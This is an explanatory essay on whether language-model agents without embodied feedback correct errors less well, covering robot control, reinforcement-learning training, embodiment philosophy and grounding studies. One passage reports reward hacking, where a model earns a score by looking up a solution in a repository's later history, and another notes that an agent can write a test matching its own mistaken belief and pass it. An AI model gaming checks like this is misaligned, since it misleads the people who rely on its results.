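# Does missing embodied feedback limit error correction in language-model agents?

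## What feedback does a body give that text does not?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. It sends a command to a tool, program or robot, reads the result, and chooses its next command. Most such agents have learned from text, images and software, and have rarely or never moved a physical object. People also learn from embodied feedback, the sensory signals that result from an agent's own physical actions. For example, a child who reaches for a cup and misses feels the miss. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and roboticists disagree about whether the lack of such feedback makes language-model agents worse at correcting their errors, partly because they mean different things by correction.

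Error correction takes four steps: detecting an error, finding its cause, repairing it and checking the repair. A robot trying to put a cup on a shelf might close its hand two centimetres to the left of the cup. A coding agent trying to fix a function that adds tax to an invoice might write a version that still fails a test, returning 100 instead of 108.

In both cases, detecting the error depends on equipment. The coding agent can catch its error because a person wrote a test. Without the test, the function returns the wrong total with no error message, which is called a silent failure. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that without a check to run, "looks done" is the only signal available. The robot may also miss its error. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) points out that, from a distance, a hand on a cup can look the same whether or not the fingers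 touch it. A touch sensor can distinguish no contact from a light touch or a firm grasp. The gripper's motor can also provide a clue, since fingers that close on air meet less resistance, and *MIM-VLA* (2026) builds a contact signal from motor readings without a calibrated force sensor. A robot with no touch or motor feedback may miss the cup and still move its empty gripper to the shelf.

If both agents detect the error, the robot still has to work out whether it misjudged the cup's position or knocked the cup aside while reaching for it. The coding agent's test message, "Expected 108, got 100", narrows down the cause further, though the function might have skipped the tax or read a rate of zero from a settings file. The coding agent then edits a file that is just as it left it, whereas the robot reaches again for a cup that may have rolled. To check the result, the coding agent reruns the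 test, and the robot lifts its hand to see whether the cup rises with it.

An agent can fix its code and still fail the task. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports on agents that control robots by writing code. In 65 episodes the code raised an error at some point, and in 62 of those the agent later got code to run, but only three episodes ended with the task done. In another 30 episodes, on the CALVIN benchmark, the code raised no error, but 24 still failed. An agent that treated error-free code as success would have missed most of these failures.

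### How outside signals reach an agent

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) sets out a version of the standard notation for reinforcement learning, which means training by trying actions and strengthening those that earn reward. An agent observes a state s and picks an action a according to its policy π(a|s), a rule or trained network that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a) and returns a reward r. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over the whole task, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A world model is a learned approximation of p. It predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the agent's actions, so the agent can simulate an action before taking it.

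External feedback is any signal about an action that comes from outside the model. In this scheme, it can be the new state, s′, which shows what happened, or the reward, r, which scores it. The agent gets both during training, but after deployment it usually gets only the new state and has to infer from that whether something went wrong. The missed cup is an example of a new state without a reward, while a failing test comes close to providing both.

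Training starts with prediction, well before any reward. The model sees part of a text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, over trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. OpenAI left the form's box for other kinds of data unticked, and robot logs or touch recordings would presumably go there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar process in less detail. That model was trained on internet data, other datasets and synthetic data, then trained further, and it outputs only text.

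During pretraining, the model's guesses are corrected against the true next token, but they don't change the text that follows. The training data surely include countless accounts of others making and repairing mistakes, but not of the model doing so itself.

Language models learn from the consequences of their own outputs only after they have been trained on existing text. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes this sequence. The developers started from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and added roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. They fine-tuned the result on example responses, many of which other models had generated, and then applied reinforcement learning. Fixed rules scored the tasks whose answers a program could verify, and grader models scored more open-ended work.

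Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, describe this last stage. The model gets a task and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. It makes an attempt, a grader (often a unit test) scores it, and the scores are used to update the model's weights to reinforce whatever succeeded. The settings include code repositories with failing tests, imitation spreadsheets and a copy of Airbnb. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the developers of a later Kimi model used 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated virtual machines, for such training. Current agents therefore learn from the results of their own actions on a large scale, but those actions are mostly commands and clicks. The scores can also be wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking,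 in which a model earns the score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution in a repository's later history.

When touch does not match expectation, a person's grip changes about 100 milliseconds after contact, and the same mismatch revises what the person expects of that surface next time, according to *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a failed test changes only the transcript that the model reads before its next step. The agent may use that transcript to fix its current action, but learning to fix such actions requires further training, which may come months later.

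A robot can get feedback as it acts even if the physical experience in its model's training came from human operators. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the first model to be called a VLA, Google's RT-2. It received an image and an instruction and put out a string of numbers that gave the robot a target position, angle and grip. The arm moved a few inches, the camera supplied a new image, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times. This is closed-loop control, because the agent can adjust after each result. An open-loop agent would carry out a fixed plan without looking. RT-2's robot data, however, came from people who steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months,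 so the physical experience in its training was theirs.

### What is special about physical feedback

Proponents of embodiment argue that physical feedback results from the agent's own actions, does not depend on what the agent believes, is continuous, arrives without a request, and can come from irreversible events. Software feedback also has some of these properties.

Handling an object can reveal properties that looking at it does not. In *Embodied Language Learning*, Amin and Rayz (2024) give the example of lifting an opaque container, which gives meaning to the idea that it is empty. They argue that learning about weight, hardness and deformability requires this kind of handling, and that a learner picks up cause and effect by trying different actions and seeing what each one changes. The argument about cause and effect largely applies to software too. An agent that deletes a line and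 reruns the test has intervened and observed the result. It can learn about a program this way, but not about physical properties such as weight.

Some text feedback is also independent of the agent's beliefs. A compiler rejects a malformed program however sure the agent was of it, just as the cup stays on the table whatever the robot's plan assumed. But coding agents can write their own tests, and an agent that wrongly believes an invoice is tax-free can write a test that expects a total of 100, without tax, and then pass it. User replies are even less dependable, because users make mistakes. The method in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) updates the agent's stored beliefs from observations of the environment, but treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until the evidence supports it, contradicts it or prompts a check. An agent with a body can still misread its feedback, since even a camera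 image needs interpreting.

Bodily feedback differs from text feedback mainly in being continuous. Camera-based touch sensors typically send 30 to 60 frames a second, and a cup can slip between one decision and the next, whereas most software stays unchanged while the model composes its next command. But a model with a robot body can't necessarily use a continuous signal. In *TacZero* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model with no extra training in touch used touch data to pull back a peg and reinsert it. If the peg slipped during a movement, or while the robot waited for the model's reply, nothing could interrupt the motion, so the system was closed loop only between commands. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) notes that fine corrections during contact need faster updates than a large vision-language network can provide. Some designers therefore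 pair the slow network with a fast one that handles the movement.

Signals that arrive without a request matter most for detection, since an agent that does not suspect an error has no reason to look for one. A person feels a cup slipping while thinking about something else. Software provides some signals of this kind. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) lists type checkers, linters (programs that flag suspicious code), tests and runtime errors as signals that a coding agent can already observe. An agent can notice a crash without looking for it, but a wrong invoice total causes no crash, so somebody has to think of testing for it. Robots have the same problem when they lack the right sensor. *TaF-VLA* (2026) calls standard vision-language-action models (VLAs) "force-blind": objects block the camera's view, cameras cannot measure force directly, and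 the training labels contain instructions like "pick up the cup" without specifying how hard to squeeze.

Physical actions can also be irreversible, which raises the stakes of a mistake more than it adds information. For enactivists, who tie thinking to the activity of a living body, having something at stake is part of what makes something an error. For training agents, irreversibility is mostly an obstacle, because common reinforcement-learning methods compare many attempts at the same task. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a task that is hard but yields at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. A sandbox can restart from the same state every time, but physical damage such as a broken cup can't be reset. Oh cites the cost, slowness and danger of real-world practice among the reasons for building world models. Some software actions are also irreversible, such as sending an email or overwriting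 a database without a backup.

### Three claims about the missing body

The claim that agents need bodies to correct themselves can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The strongest version of the claim is that correction is impossible without a body. A single bodiless agent that detects an error, finds its cause, repairs it and checks the repair would refute this. A coding agent that fixes the invoice function and reruns the test appears to do all four. Defenders can reply that the total was wrong only from the point of view of whoever wrote the test, so the agent corrected no error of its own. This reply shifts the question from what agents do to what counts as an error, which no test of behaviour could settle. If correction means the four steps, the coding agent is strong evidence against the claim.

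A more modest claim is that agents can learn to correct errors without a body, but learn it less well. Amin and Rayz motivate this claim, though their argument is more about understanding language than correcting errors. A fair test would give one copy of a model physical practice and another copy an equal amount of software practice, then compare how well each corrects errors in tasks new to both. Both copies would need to see the same number of failures, because physical practice exposes an agent to many failures, and that exposure alone might explain its advantage. It would count against the claim if the two copies performed equally well, or if the copy without physical practice caught up after training on more failures.

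*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that training without a body can teach a model some error correction. In one task, the model had to find a path through a grid. Early in training, it declared the destination unreachable, received a written critique pointing out a legal move, and found the right path on its second attempt. By the end of training, it could solve such a problem on the first attempt. When the model was trained the same way but with only a score and no critique, it answered "infeasible" for every grid. The experiment included no physically trained model, so it does not rule out that a body would help. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because training on robot tasks can weaken a model's language ability. Amin and Rayz note that this happened to PaLM-E, an earlier Google robotics model, especially in its smaller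 versions.

The remaining claim is that correction fails only when no informative signal arrives at run time, and that it makes no difference whether the signal comes from a fingertip or a test suite. There is good evidence that the information in the signal matters. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), agents played a text-based game and received one of several kinds of message after a failed command. Messages that located the failure and listed valid alternatives raised the success rate by 42 to 44 percentage points over raw diagnostics, while messages that only located the failure helped very little.

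Agents sometimes fail to correct errors even when they receive an informative signal, which is evidence against the claim that they fail only for lack of one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models on tool use and found that all six became more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail with an error message. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, because the models tended to copy it. On a separate code-repair test, the error report pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, so they were not simply unable to read error messages. Larger models may well copy less. Robot models showed a related weakness in *Spotter* (2026), where telling them what had gone wrong helped only slightly more than letting them try again at random. An informative signal may be necessary for correcting many errors, but an agent must also have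 learned to act on it.

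## Why do embodiment theorists think error correction needs a body?

Philosophers who argue that thinking depends on the body have mostly written about meaning, perception and agency, and seldom about correcting mistakes. Their arguments apply to error correction only with an extra premise, which is often the weakest part. The arguments about what symbols mean and what makes something an error could be sound even if a bodiless agent corrected its mistakes as well as any person. Those about perceiving through movement, and about distinguishing the effects of one's own actions from other changes in the world, predict that a bodiless agent would have deficits an experiment could detect.

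### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things they are about. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Someone who already spoke another language would find this hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would go from one meaningless shape to the next for ever. Harnad thought that the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules about their shapes, was in much the same position. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

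1. A purely symbolic system connects its symbols only to other symbols.
2. Symbols mean something to a system only if some of them connect to things in the world without an outside interpreter's help.
3. So the symbols of a purely symbolic system mean nothing to it, and any meaning they have comes from the people who read them.

Harnad's proposed remedy starts with the senses. A system would form analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes horses cast on a retina, and use them to judge how alike two horses look. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could learn the rest of the language from definitions. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad separates direct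 grounding, through sensing and moving, from indirect grounding, through words.

The argument needs some adapting for language models because they are neural networks, not rule-based symbol systems. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that Harnad thought neural networks could link names to objects but not compose symbols into larger expressions. A model trained only on text has nearly the opposite abilities, since it composes sentences fluently but has never received sensory input from the objects it names, such as horses.

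This argument extends to error correction only if a system can't notice a false statement that means nothing to it. The agent that repaired the invoice function casts doubt on that premise, because it could have acted on the failed test even if the word "tax" meant nothing to it. The premise is more plausible when nobody has written a test, because the agent then has to know what a statement is about to know where to look for errors.

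The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reconstructs the modern version of the argument: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models lack genuine thought. Chalmers rejects the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental imagery, but judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is some further reason to doubt it.

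He then looks for one among theories in which concepts are built from sensory experience, or thought depends on the body, on action or on the thinker's surroundings. For each theory, he finds it plausible that some thoughts work this way but sees little reason to believe that all do. The concept of red may well be partly sensory, for example, but we can infer little from that about the concept of two.

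Chalmers calls these arguments "far from conclusive", and one can doubt whether conceiving of a pure thinker shows that one could exist. He also accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp the concepts of red or loud, or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could read and write, it could think about many more things, because language links its users to what they talk about. For example, it could think about Barack Obama after reading enough about him, without having seen him. This suggests that how much a lack of senses limits error correction depends on the subject matter, since a being without senses could find the faulty step in a proof but could not feel a bicycle starting to tip.

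In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) offer a different reply, which targets Harnad's remedy. They point out that tying the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only ties one representation to another, and something still has to make the image about dogs. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings would have extremely rich sensory and motor representations. Like a language model, though, it would have learned from records of other people's interactions with the world.

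On their account, a representation is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing through a chain of causes, and if learning or selection has given it a function that it can fail to perform, which allows it to be wrong. Language models get the causal chain through testimony, just as most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. They can get the function from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training rewards the kinds of answer they prefer. After such training, a false answer fails by a standard that depends on how the world is, not only on which word usually comes next.

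If this is right, a model can make errors about the world without having a body. One objection is that raters reward what looks true to them, so the model's function may be to convince raters. This objection is weaker when a program checks the answer, though a program can be fooled too. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that how accurate a system is does not affect whether it has the function of being accurate, and they take no position on whether language models understand anything. A model can be wrong without noticing it, so even one with well-grounded representations could be very bad at checking its work.

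They concede that the sensorigraph recordings would contain far more information than text does about how the world is structured and what happens when people act on it. This difference, which they treat as one of degree, is a reason to expect a model trained on text to do worse at physical tasks, whatever one thinks about meaning.

### Having something to lose

The enactivists, among them Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, start from what living things have to do to stay alive. An organism continually rebuilds itself, a process that Varela and Humberto Maturana named autopoiesis, and it dies if it stops. This gives it a stake in what happens. Heat, food and poison are good or bad for it because of what they do to its chances of continuing. One can put the argument about error like this:

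1. Something is an error for a system only if it falls short of a norm that is the system's own.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it keeps itself in existence through its own activity and could fail to do so.
3. Language models do not keep themselves in existence.
4. So nothing is an error for a language model, although its outputs may be errors for the people who use it.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply embodiment theory to language models in the most detail. They require three things of an agent, and their example of something with all three is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It has individuality because its metabolism produces its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has normativity because this self-production makes sugar good for it and makes a chemical that damages its membrane bad. It also has interactional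 asymmetry, which means it is the source of its interactions with its environment, because it regulates its own swimming to reach the sugar.

They argue that ChatGPT fails the requirement of individuality because people and machines outside it keep it running. It also fails the requirement of normativity, because its developers chose the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and because the model runs no risk of falling apart if it does badly. They are less severe about interactional asymmetry. A chatbot responds to prompts, but software that feeds a model's outputs back to it lets the model shape more of its own situation. Two years later, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) considered newer agents in *Incorporating Machine-Others* and reached the same overall conclusion. They write that human purposes structure the text language models produce, but that the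 models have no purposes of their own.

The theory has difficulty with the many norms people hold themselves to that have nothing to do with survival. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof, for example, is in no danger. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that habits and identities can also sustain themselves through activity. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because writing well is part of who they take themselves to be. This makes the theory more plausible for humans, but also makes it depend less on flesh and metabolism. A language model then falls short because its weights normally stay fixed, so it isn't changed by what it does. A program that kept learning from its own actions would come closer to meeting the condition, even without a body.

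Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, are sympathetic to enactivism, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They ask what self-maintenance should mean for a machine, and mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates. They also separate two questions that the argument about norms conflates: whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard it uses comes from itself. A temperature controller continuously measures how far it is from its target, but somebody else chose that target. A reinforcement-learning agent can judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but it does so using a reward that somebody else defined.

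All four steps of error correction require evaluation, but none requires the agent to have set the standard itself. An accountant can correct an invoice using a tax rate that someone else set. An enactivist could reply that the accountant cares about getting it right and so checks without being asked. This is a fair point about detection, but training can reward checking, and an agent that checks its work for a reward still checks it. Having its own norms also doesn't guarantee an agent much skill at correcting errors, since the bacterium has such norms but can't find out why the sugar ran out.

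Barandiaran and Almendros make one claim about behaviour. They argue that the lack of norms shows in ChatGPT's failure to recognise its own mistakes, since a model never realises that it has gone wrong unless somebody prompts it to look. But they grant that models can typically find errors in their earlier output when asked. Such models already have the ability to find errors, and a few lines of code can prompt them to use it after every step. Experiments with particular models are needed to determine whether they re-examine their work unprompted and whether they do it well. The answers may change with training, although the facts about metabolism will not. Barandiaran and Almendros call it an open empirical issue whether language models can operate as if they were agents.

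### Perceiving by moving

The theory of sensorimotor contingencies comes closer to predicting how an agent will perform. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) describes seeing as a way of exploring the world, guided by practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensory input changes with movement. When the eyes turn left, for example, everything in the visual field shifts right. When the head turns, the timing and loudness of a sound change at each ear, which helps to locate the source. People learn how a cloth feels by moving a hand across it.

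The premise is that perceiving consists in using knowledge of how one's movements change one's sensory input, and the conclusion is that a system that doesn't move, or lacks this knowledge, does not perceive. This extends fairly naturally to error correction, because an agent that knows how its input should change when it moves can notice when that change doesn't happen, and can move again to find out why. For example, a person who sees an odd patch on a wall can lean to one side. If the patch slides across the wall, it is probably a reflection.

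Rafiee and Sutton draw a prediction from this, using an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched enough traffic lights can predict green, then yellow, then red. But watching hasn't taught it what to do if the light breaks, such as pressing the crossing button or looking for the fault. An enactive system could intervene and explore. Rafiee and Sutton say the two systems differ in kind rather than in accuracy.

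The criticism is fair for a model that has only watched videos, but weaker against an agent that acts through software. Such an agent can also intervene, and reinforcement learning lets it practise the contingencies between its commands and their results. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied, and they acknowledge that their concepts are not yet precise enough to test. If tools do count, the theory gives a reason to let agents act during training, but no particular reason to give them physical bodies. Otherwise, its defenders need to explain what bodily movement teaches that issuing commands does not.

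### Kittens, prisms and wheelchairs

The best-known evidence that perceptual skills depend on self-produced movement comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism passed its movements on to the other, which was kept from walking, so both saw much the same changing scene. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive kittens gave no sign of doing so.

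In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested whether the passive kittens had become too inhibited to react to what they saw. Each kitten saw the world through one eye while it walked and through the other while the apparatus carried it. The same kitten then passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second, which general inhibition can't explain.

But attention might explain the original result. In 1988, Walk and colleagues gave some carried kittens toy cars to watch, and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to tell depth on the cliff, even though they had not walked. They could still move their heads, so they were not entirely passive. Still, the finding suggests that walking may have helped in the original experiment mainly by giving the kittens a reason to look.

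Held's experiments on people led to a similar dispute. Volunteers looked through prisms that shifted everything sideways and tried to mark the corners of a square. Those who watched their hands as they moved them learned to compensate, but those who watched an experimenter move their hands did not. Several later research groups found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving. One possible explanation is that the mismatch between where a hand looks to be and where it feels to be is enough to cause the learning. If so, the learner would not need to move but would still need to feel where its hand was.

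Learning from bodily feedback may not carry over from one behaviour to another. In a pair of experiments, people wearing prisms learned to judge directions correctly if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Held and Mikaelian concluded that the feedback has to come from the specific behaviour that needs correcting. If something similar holds for artificial agents, practice with grasping would do little to improve coding, or vice versa. A body would then help an agent correct bodily errors without making it better at correcting errors in general.

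All of this evidence relies on analogy. The kittens had seen almost nothing outside the carousel, whereas a language model has read more than any person could. The cliff test also measures whether an animal can use vision to guide its steps. Error correction often requires that ability but is not the same thing.

### Telling one's own effects from the world's

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that AI developers build minds in the opposite order from biology. A child handles things before learning words for them, so the word "fragile" attaches to an existing understanding that cups can break. Developers of most robot models start with a network trained on language and then add images and actions. The authors are concerned about requests like "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", where a robot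 has to turn a word into an appropriate grip.

They support the argument with five examples of brain systems, including those for navigation, exploration and regulating the body's internal state. Internal regulation supplies signals of success and failure, such as hunger and pain, that nobody has to design as a reward. The example most relevant to finding the cause of an error is an animal's ability to distinguish what it did from what happened to it. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends the sensory systems a copy of the command, or of the sensations it should produce. Neuroscientists call this an efference copy. The sensory systems use it to cancel the input expected from the movement, and whatever is left probably came from outside.

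In symbols, if o is the input that arrives after an action and ô is the input that the agent predicted from that action, the remainder is

e = o − ô.

Suppose a robot intends to move a cup ten centimetres to the right and its arm moves that far, but it sees the cup move fifteen. The five-centimetre remainder shows that something unexpected happened and how large the effect was, but the robot still has to work out the cause. Somebody may have bumped the table, or the cup may have slid in the gripper. Without the prediction of ten centimetres, the robot would know only that the cup had moved fifteen.

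The resulting argument about correction goes a step beyond what Pezzulo and colleagues claim:

1. To repair an error reliably, an agent has to tell whether its own action caused the unwanted result.
2. Animals learn to tell by predicting the sensory results of their own movements and comparing.
3. Language models learn mostly from records of what others did, in which no command of the model's own precedes the result.
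4. So language models will tend to misjudge which errors are their own doing.

Unlike the argument about norms, this one predicts a measurable deficit. Researchers could have an agent edit a program while, in half the trials, someone else changes the settings file without the agent's knowledge, and then count how often the agent attributes a failing test to its own edit. Held made a related point about animals in 1965, arguing that only an organism that takes account of its own motor commands can distinguish the movement of objects from the movement of its body.

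The best reply is that a software agent already has a copy of its commands. The transcript lists each command with its result, and version control can show which lines the agent changed and which somebody else did. But the transcript usually lacks a prediction to compare with the result. Developers could train an agent to write one before each action, or give it a world model that generates one, and neither requires a body. A robot, though, often has to make the comparison while its hand is still moving, and a written prediction would come too late.

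Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the biology can show about machines. They write that nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, and that passive and active learning may produce similar representations of some domains, such as space. Their description of AI training as largely passive is accurate for pretraining but less so for the reinforcement learning that follows.

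### Corrections that other people wrote down

Training text records many corrections made by people with bodies. Repair manuals, recipes, surgical reports and forum posts about stripped screws describe what went wrong, how somebody found out and what they did next. Barandiaran and Almendros, despite their doubts about agency, describe the training corpus as a kind of body, a product of embodied human activity that carries the structure of human purposes and experience. A model could inherit knowledge from such records without repeating the experience, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of testimony. On this view, a language model has embodied feedback secondhand, through other people's records of it.

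How much this helps depends on what people write down. A cook may write that a sauce has split and that a spoonful of hot water will bring it back, but won't describe how their fingers adjusted the spoon, because they made those adjustments in a fraction of a second without noticing. People also write more about problems that somebody solved than about those they gave up on. A model trained on text should therefore be good at suggesting why a sauce split, and much worse at the movements that rescue it.

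Chalmers thinks that even this gap may be smaller than it looks. He cites work in which researchers adapted the internal representations of text-only models to control a body after only brief further training, and concludes that a language model's knowledge about actions is not hugely different from the know-how of a model that performs them. He also notes that GPT-4 scored about the same on standardised exams with or without training on images, though such exams are a poor test of the benefits of having senses. If brief training is enough, text has already taught the model much of what it needs, and a body would mainly provide the final practice. But the embodiment theorists are right about recovering from physical slips if robots need long physical practice to learn it, whatever one concludes about meaning and norms.

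## What do language models know about the physical world without having touched it?

If text passes on much of what people learn through their bodies, a model trained on text should largely agree with people about what things look, feel and smell like, but agree less about experiences that people seldom write down. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's ratings of about 4,442 words, taken from two large surveys, with four models' answers to the same questions.

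In one survey, 829 people rated words on seven qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five, plus sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would score.

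The simplest measure of similarity was a rank correlation for each quality, which is 1 if the model and the people ranked all the words in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Correlations were above 0.5 for most non-sensory qualities, but significantly weaker for the senses and movement.

People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as a second person did. The model did about as well in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory qualities (four models on seven qualities), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of the sensory and movement cases involved GPT-4.

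A further measure, representational similarity analysis, takes several qualities into account at once. Pasta and roses may both score high for smell, for example, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. The researchers treated each word's ratings as coordinates and calculated the distance between every pair of words x and y,

d(x, y) = √Σᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two words' ratings on quality i. They then correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory qualities, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. All four models were therefore weak on movement, but they differed in how well they did on the senses.

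The paper gives two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed text would help if the first explanation is right, but the study can't show which one is.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly in qualities that correlate with vision in people's ratings, including touch. The strength of that correlation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But image training wasn't the only difference between the newer and older models. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people about taste fell short of human agreement by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4's by only 0.05. Pictures are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 much about taste, so a larger network or more text probably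 accounts for some of the improvement.

### Knowledge that has to be asked for

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "theory". Following an earlier study of people, each model was asked to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensory or motor content, feelings and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For "art", a colourful painting would count as sensory and a sense of awe as a feeling.

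For each of the four types of answer, the researchers measured how often a model and people gave that type for each noun, and correlated the two across all the nouns. They then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached 0.38, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment with 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37 and the estimate for people was 0.92. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models' answers were much more similar to one another's than to people's.

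Only part of this large gap concerns the physical world. The models differed from people mainly in giving more verbal associations and fewer feelings. Their overall share of sensory and motor answers was close to the human share, but they gave those answers for different words. Models with only pretraining agreed with people somewhat better, which suggests that later training contributes to the gap.

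The same models did much better when they rated words directly. On 751 nouns and 14 qualities, including colour, touch and movement, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models scored higher. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tests, models reached 78% of the human ceiling on the rating task and 32% on the open-ended listing task.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover this knowledge when asked but don't draw on it as people do when answering freely. Similarly, an agent might know that a full cup spills when it tilts but not think of that while planning to move one. It would then make errors that it could have predicted if asked, and a standing instruction to consider what might spill, slip or break could help it more than additional facts would. The experiment is only indirect evidence about planning, though, because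 thinking of courts before anger on hearing the word "justice" isn't a mistake.

### How much text alone can teach

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement by examining a model's internal representations. They mainly studied LLaMA3-70B, which was trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which it had to supply the word. It gave the right word about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers used the model's internal activity while it processed the new description as its representation of the concept.

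These representations predicted how people rate things on particular features, such as how fast animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. They were less accurate at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They matched people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68% set by people's own consistency. The model did worst when people had chosen mainly by colour or texture.

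The two teams' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. People often write that cheetahs are fast and elephants are large, but seldom write about how much they use their torso to do something. The methods also differ. Qihui Xu and colleagues asked models for ratings, whereas Ningyu Xu and colleagues calculated predictions from a model's internal activity. The second team acknowledges that a model doesn't necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text, so, as in the word-listing experiments, a model may contain knowledge that it doesn't use.

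Other work also suggests that language carries a good deal of sensory information. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 sorted identical colour codes into different categories depending on whether it was asked in English or Russian. Its answers therefore depended on how speakers of each language divide up colours, as well as on the colours themselves.

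### What blind people know about appearance

People blind from birth, like language models, have to learn about colour without seeing it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 of them and a group of sighted volunteers to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

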